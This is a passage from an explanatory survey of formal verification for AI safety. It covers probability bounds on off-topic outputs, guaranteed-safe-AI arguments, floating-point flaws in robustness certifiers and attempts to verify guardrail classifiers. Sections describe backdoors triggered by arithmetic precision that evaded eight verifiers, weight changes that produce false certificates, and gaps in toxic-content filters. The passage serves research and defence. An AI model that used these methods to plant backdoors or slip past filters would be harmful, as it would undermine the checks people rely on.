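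If the guide gives an on-topic response a probability of 0.2 per token, the response passes easily, because the model's 0.5 is only 2.5 times as large. The bound on the response's probability is above 1, so it doesn't limit that probability.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of the on-topic texts. In each test, at least 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical system, the median bound was about 10²⁴ times smaller than the probability that the large model gave the same text after an ordinary prompt.

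Stricter bounds mean more refusals. To bring the bound for every off-topic text in the medical test below 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject about 15% of on-topic texts. The large model alone answered 73.4% of a set of medical research questions correctly. When an answer counted as correct only if VALID would also accept the question's reference answer, the score was 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰.

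### From one response to all forbidden responses

The bound covers all prompts but only one response at a time. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year. If the bound on the probability of one forbidden response is 10⁻⁹, the service should return that response less than once a year on average, even if every prompt comes from an attacker. But a harmful message can have many wordings, and if 1,000 responses are forbidden, each with a bound of 10⁻⁹, the service could return forbidden responses up to 315 times a year on average.

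Adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses of length N gives a total of at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(F)

where G(F) is the probability that the guide produces any of them. The problem then concerns only the guide, a much smaller model that has no prompt to attack. It is still a hard problem. With k = 3, T = 1 and 20 tokens, a total below 10⁻⁹ requires G(F) to be below about 10⁻²⁷, and by the 3/n rule no feasible sample could show that.

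The guide also scores a response without its context. "Once a year" gets the same bound whether the question is how often to file a tax return or how often to shower, though it is a sensible answer only to the first. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide may not distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it can't ensure that the medical advice is right.

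### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue for building AI systems around proofs of safety. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can bound the probability of harm without ruling harm out.

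The main argument for such proofs is that tests can't rule out a rare disaster, especially if an attacker or the system itself can seek out the untested cases. A regulator can also check a proof without relying on the developer's judgement. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, called for upper bounds on harmful behaviour in a separate 2024 essay, which Emde and colleagues cite as a motivation for their work.

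One objection is that a proof needs a formal specification, but people disagree about what counts as harm, and nobody has written a formal definition that covers every request a chatbot might receive. Proving that a model meets a poor specification can be worse than having no proof if it makes people less careful. Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't need to cover everything to be useful. "The aircraft never come within a given distance" and "the model never prints this password" are precise, and a written specification at least lets others see what it leaves out. This is a good argument for proofs in narrow systems, but for a general assistant, the harms that are easiest to specify may not be the ones that matter most.

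World models raise a similar difficulty. A proof about ACAS Xu needs equations for the motion of two aircraft. A proof that a chatbot's answer causes no harm would need a model of what readers do with it. Even in physics, as Rump's example of a heated metal strip showed, a correct proof about an approximate model can be misleading about the original problem. A world model can, however, include uncertainty. For instance, it can allow for any pilot reaction within a wide range, and a monitor can trigger a fallback if the actual reaction falls outside that range. But a wider range makes the proof harder, and for human behaviour the range may have to be so wide that no useful system meets the specification.

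Errors in a world model also affect proofs and counterexamples differently. Bak and Tran found ACAS Xu unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors and pilots who obey at once. Those generous assumptions made their result more convincing, but would have made a proof of safety weak evidence about real flights.

The third objection is scale. Gross and colleagues point out that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer. The best proofs here cover a one-layer model that compares numbers and feed-forward networks with a few hundred neurons. One reply is that, instead of analysing the large network, a verifier can check each plan or program the network produces, or a small component around it, as VALID does. Another is that AI systems can search for the proofs. This is safe in principle because a proof checker's verdict doesn't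 depend on where the proof came from, just as the residual bound for linear equations doesn't depend on how anyone found the solution.

Both replies make proofs more practical for tasks with a clear specification, such as writing a program that must meet stated requirements. They help less with open-ended conversation. A better search won't help if no short proof exists, and checking each output still requires a formal definition of acceptable outputs.

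## When is a valid-looking certificate wrong or beside the point?

A certificate can mislead by being false of the program that runs, or by being true but having little to do with safety. A false certificate usually results from a proof about an idealised version of the program. The simplest cause is a faulty formula, as with the cache bound that passed 32,256 checks, but certificates based on correct theorems can be false too.

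### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The order of addition can therefore change the result. Added from left to right, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ gives the correct result, 2. If the processor starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones one at a time, both are lost to rounding and the result is 0. A parallel processor may use either order, depending on the software library, the hardware and the number of inputs it processes together.

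Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed program could return. Interval arithmetic guarantees only the first. Adding the sum from left to right requires no rounding, so the enclosure is [2, 2], which doesn't contain the 0 that another order would give. In that order, outward rounding gives [0, 4], which contains both results. The verifier is practically sound if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program, but it usually lacks this information.

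An attacker can exploit this gap. Szász and colleagues built sums like this one into a network that recognises handwritten digits and used them as switches for a backdoor. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none reliably detected the backdoors triggered by precision or the hardest one triggered by the order of addition. That last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight software and hardware settings they tried, but it could in a different setting.

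### Flaws in a certifier's own code

The certifier must also compute its numbers correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three exploitable flaws in the software of Leino and colleagues' Lipschitz-based certifier, even though the theorem behind it is correct.

The first was that the program certified the answer at every radius when all classes had the same score, even though such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs like this.

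The second flaw made the program underestimate the Lipschitz constants of layers with small weights. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before rescaling it, which distorted the result for very short vectors. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the program reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. An attack within that radius changed the answer for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The third flaw was that extremely small weights could round the constants to zero, so that the program certified every answer.

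A more basic problem was the use of *power iteration* to compute the constants, since it can underestimate a matrix's norm. It repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a starting vector and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. No vector is stretched by more than the norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. *Gram iteration* instead repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the new matrix's norm, and takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring, so its estimate is never below the norm of M. For the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has norm 2, one step of power iteration from (1, 1) gives about 1.96, and one step of Gram iteration gives about 2.03.

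| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If the margin is 1.98 and the radius is 1, a certifier that stops power iteration after one step will issue a certificate, even though the true constant of 2 is too large to justify it. If power iteration started from (0, 1), it would return 1 at every step.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and its proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. On a digit classifier, it certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the old software, so the old software's flaws mattered little for a normally trained network, though they do matter when an attacker has chosen the weights or the inputs.

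### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

The Dafny specification still describes a network that computes with real numbers. Like Leino and colleagues' version, the certifier requires the top class's score to lead every other class's by more than Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the lead and ε is the radius. L usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, so the check might seem to leave enough room for rounding errors.

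Earlier work showed that rounding error can make a certificate wrong. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to refute the claims of a verifier that did not account for it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images, caused by rounding in the calculation of the radius.

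Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from the Dafny certifier and found 30 for each of three image classifiers. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search around ordinary test images found none at the radii normally used, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

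An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But in 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million and then subtracting it turns both 0.30 and 0.33 into 0.3125. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

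A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's new check therefore treats rounding separately:

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here m is the lead that the program computes at the given input. E₁ bounds the rounding error in that lead, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at any other input in the ball. With m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the old check passes with 0.5 to spare. The new check passes with 0.25 to spare if E₁ is 0.1 and E₂ is 0.15, but fails if both are 0.3. The program finds the two bounds layer by layer, using a recurrence like the one for rounding errors in transformers, and checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

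Running the network on an input in 64-bit arithmetic can tighten the bounds. The 32-bit error at that input is at most the distance between the 32-bit and 64-bit results, plus a tiny proved bound on the 64-bit error. The sizes of the 64-bit results also help limit the error elsewhere in the ball. The table shows the share of test inputs that each version certified.

| Task | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
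|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The colour photographs' input vectors are about 207 times as long as the permitted change, compared with 35 times for the characters, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Network size doesn't explain the large loss for the photographs, since the 62-class character classifier has the same hidden layers and lost little.

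The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the normal radii on the three altered networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, it certified nothing on any network. This is a serious limit for language models, which often run in 16-bit formats, although a proof that accounted for more precise accumulation in hardware might do better. The theory also assumes activation functions that don't round, which rules out softmax, and it doesn't yet cover residual connections. Murray expects each to add one more term to the bound.

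### What a proof still takes on trust

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq but ran the experiments with a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has verified. The networks also had to run in software that followed the arithmetic the theory assumes, so Murray avoided TensorFlow, whose 32-bit calculations replace the very smallest numbers with zero.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce the number of such assumptions by using a single definition of a network, written in the proof assistant Lean, to run, train and verify it. Some components still lie outside the proof, and any of them can make a certificate false for the deployed model.

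| Component | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Export to the verifier | The verifier receives a slightly different model, for example with the wrong attention mask |
| Compiler | It merges or reorders operations |
| Graphics-processor programs and libraries | They add numbers in another order when the batch size changes |
| Number format | The deployed model uses less precision than the proof assumes |
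| Hardware | It departs from the arithmetic standard or has a fault |
| Proof checker and axioms | An error lets a false theorem pass |

Removing these assumptions can greatly increase computing time. In one search for a safe controller, an ordinary program took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. Verified software can also prove less. On 30 test problems with handwritten digits, the methods that run inside Lean proved at most 6 safe, while an external program found stronger bounds that would establish 13, though these bounds count as proved only once Lean has checked them.

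### True certificates for wrong answers

Murray's results, assuming exact arithmetic, show how often a wrong answer receives a robustness certificate:

| Task | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certified answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 62.69% | 24% |

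A safety filter can fail in the same way. If it classifies a harmful request as safe by a wide margin, a sound certifier will certify that label for the request and every small variation of it.

Cullen and colleagues argue in their position paper that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure. They point out that a certificate can be issued for a wrong answer or an already altered input, and that a certificate for one measure of distance may not cover an attack that is small by another. For example, if an image with 784 pixels has a certified Euclidean radius of 0.3, the certificate covers changing every pixel by 0.01, which moves the image by 0.28, but not changing every pixel by 0.02, which moves it by 0.56. A viewer might not notice either change. A slight rotation can move an image even further.

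Certificates can also help an attacker. Someone who knows that no image within a distance of 0.3 of the original changes the model's answer can skip that region and search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The argument about altered inputs has a good reply. If an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the altered input has a certificate of radius ε, then the original input is inside the certified ball and the model would have given it the same answer. An altered input that changed the model's answer can be certified only if the attacker moved it further than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates work against attackers with a known limit on how far they can move an input.

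Developers can account for wrong answers by reporting the share of test inputs that are both certified and correct. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores only 10%. Users can't tell from this score whether a particular answer is right, but it does give a lower bound on accuracy against a bounded attacker for inputs like those in the test set.

The reply depends on the limit ε being realistic. It may be realistic for a camera system if an attacker can add only faint noise to the image. It rarely is for a chatbot, because the attacker usually writes the whole prompt, so there is no original prompt that it has to stay close to.

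Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree that certificates improve security but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead developers to neglect other defences. They don't test this prediction, and it is a stronger argument for describing certificates carefully than for giving them up.

### Verifying a filter for harmful content

Many companies protect a language model with a *guardrail classifier*, a second model that scores an exchange for harmfulness and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three of these classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and then tried to prove that each one blocks a whole region of toxic content.

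Since nobody can list all toxic texts, Kezins and colleagues defined the region inside the model. Each classifier turns an exchange into a single vector, and its last layer turns the vector into a score. They ran 10,000 exchanges labelled as toxic through each classifier and collected the vectors. They then rotated the axes to follow the main directions in the data and drew the smallest box, or *hyper-rectangle*, that contained all the vectors. In a second version, they grouped similar vectors and drew a box around each group.

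The last layer computes

score = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Since σ always increases, the lowest score in a box occurs where the sum is smallest. The program finds that point by taking the lower end of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper end of each coordinate with a negative weight. For example, suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, x₁ lies between 1 and 3, and x₂ lies between 0 and 1. The smallest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. The classifier therefore blocks every vector in the box if the threshold is 0.5, but lets (1, 1) through if the threshold is 0.8. The result is exact because the calculation covers only one simple layer.

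Every test failed because the toxic region contained a vector that the classifier would class as safe. This was true for all three classifiers, at both thresholds, and with one box or several.

### Do the failing vectors correspond to real prompts?

A failing vector may not correspond to any text. It combines the worst value of every coordinate, and the vectors of real exchanges may never come close to that combination. Kezins and colleagues couldn't convert such vectors back into prompts.

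They found real failures more directly, by looking at the scores of the 10,000 exchanges used to draw the boxes. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. A single box around all 10,000 vectors must contain these failures, so its test was bound to fail, and running the classifier on the same exchanges would have shown this. With several boxes, the grouping may leave unusual vectors out of every box, so the tests could have failed because of real exchanges or because of corners containing no exchanges.

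Also, not every low score was clearly a mistake. In one published example, the user writes a list of sexist remarks and the model replies with an irrelevant comment about news articles. A filter should block this exchange if its job is to catch offensive prompts, but not if its job is to catch harmful replies. The labels settle the question for the test, but another developer could reasonably choose differently.

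Lowering the threshold catches more toxic exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. When Kezins and colleagues lowered BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13, it caught all 100 toxic exchanges in a test set, up from 86, but it also blocked 59 of the 100 harmless ones, up from 6.

### Regions with other shapes

Kezins and colleagues also described the toxic vectors with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which gives more weight to regions where vectors are common. The last layer turns each Gaussian into a bell curve of values before σ, so the program can calculate how much of the curve lies above the threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.5 after σ corresponds to 0 before it, so if the curve has mean 1.28 and standard deviation 1, about 90% of it lies above the threshold.

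The table compares these estimates with the share of the 100 toxic test exchanges that each classifier blocked.

| Classifier | Threshold | Gaussian estimate | Blocked in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |

The test results look somewhat better than they should because Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same exchanges. Even so, a gap as large as that between 55% and 86% suggests that the Gaussians describe the vectors poorly. The estimate of 100% for BERT can't be exactly true of real exchanges, since at least one of the 10,000 scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. Such estimates are exact for the fitted distribution, but they guarantee nothing about actual toxic text unless the fit is good.

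Even if every box had passed, the proof would have covered only the last layer. It would have shown that the classifier blocks any exchange whose vector falls inside a box, but not that a new toxic exchange produces such a vector. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes from 9,900 toxic exchanges and checked whether the vectors of 100 others fell inside. The single box contained 83% of the new vectors for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama.

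They attribute Llama's low figure to how larger models spread out their representations of harm, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. A new vector has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the previous 9,900 in any one coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, it would fall inside the whole box about 86% of the time with 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, and about 44% with Llama's 4,096. Types of harm missing from the 10,000 exchanges, such as instructions for weapons or encouragement of self-harm, have no box.
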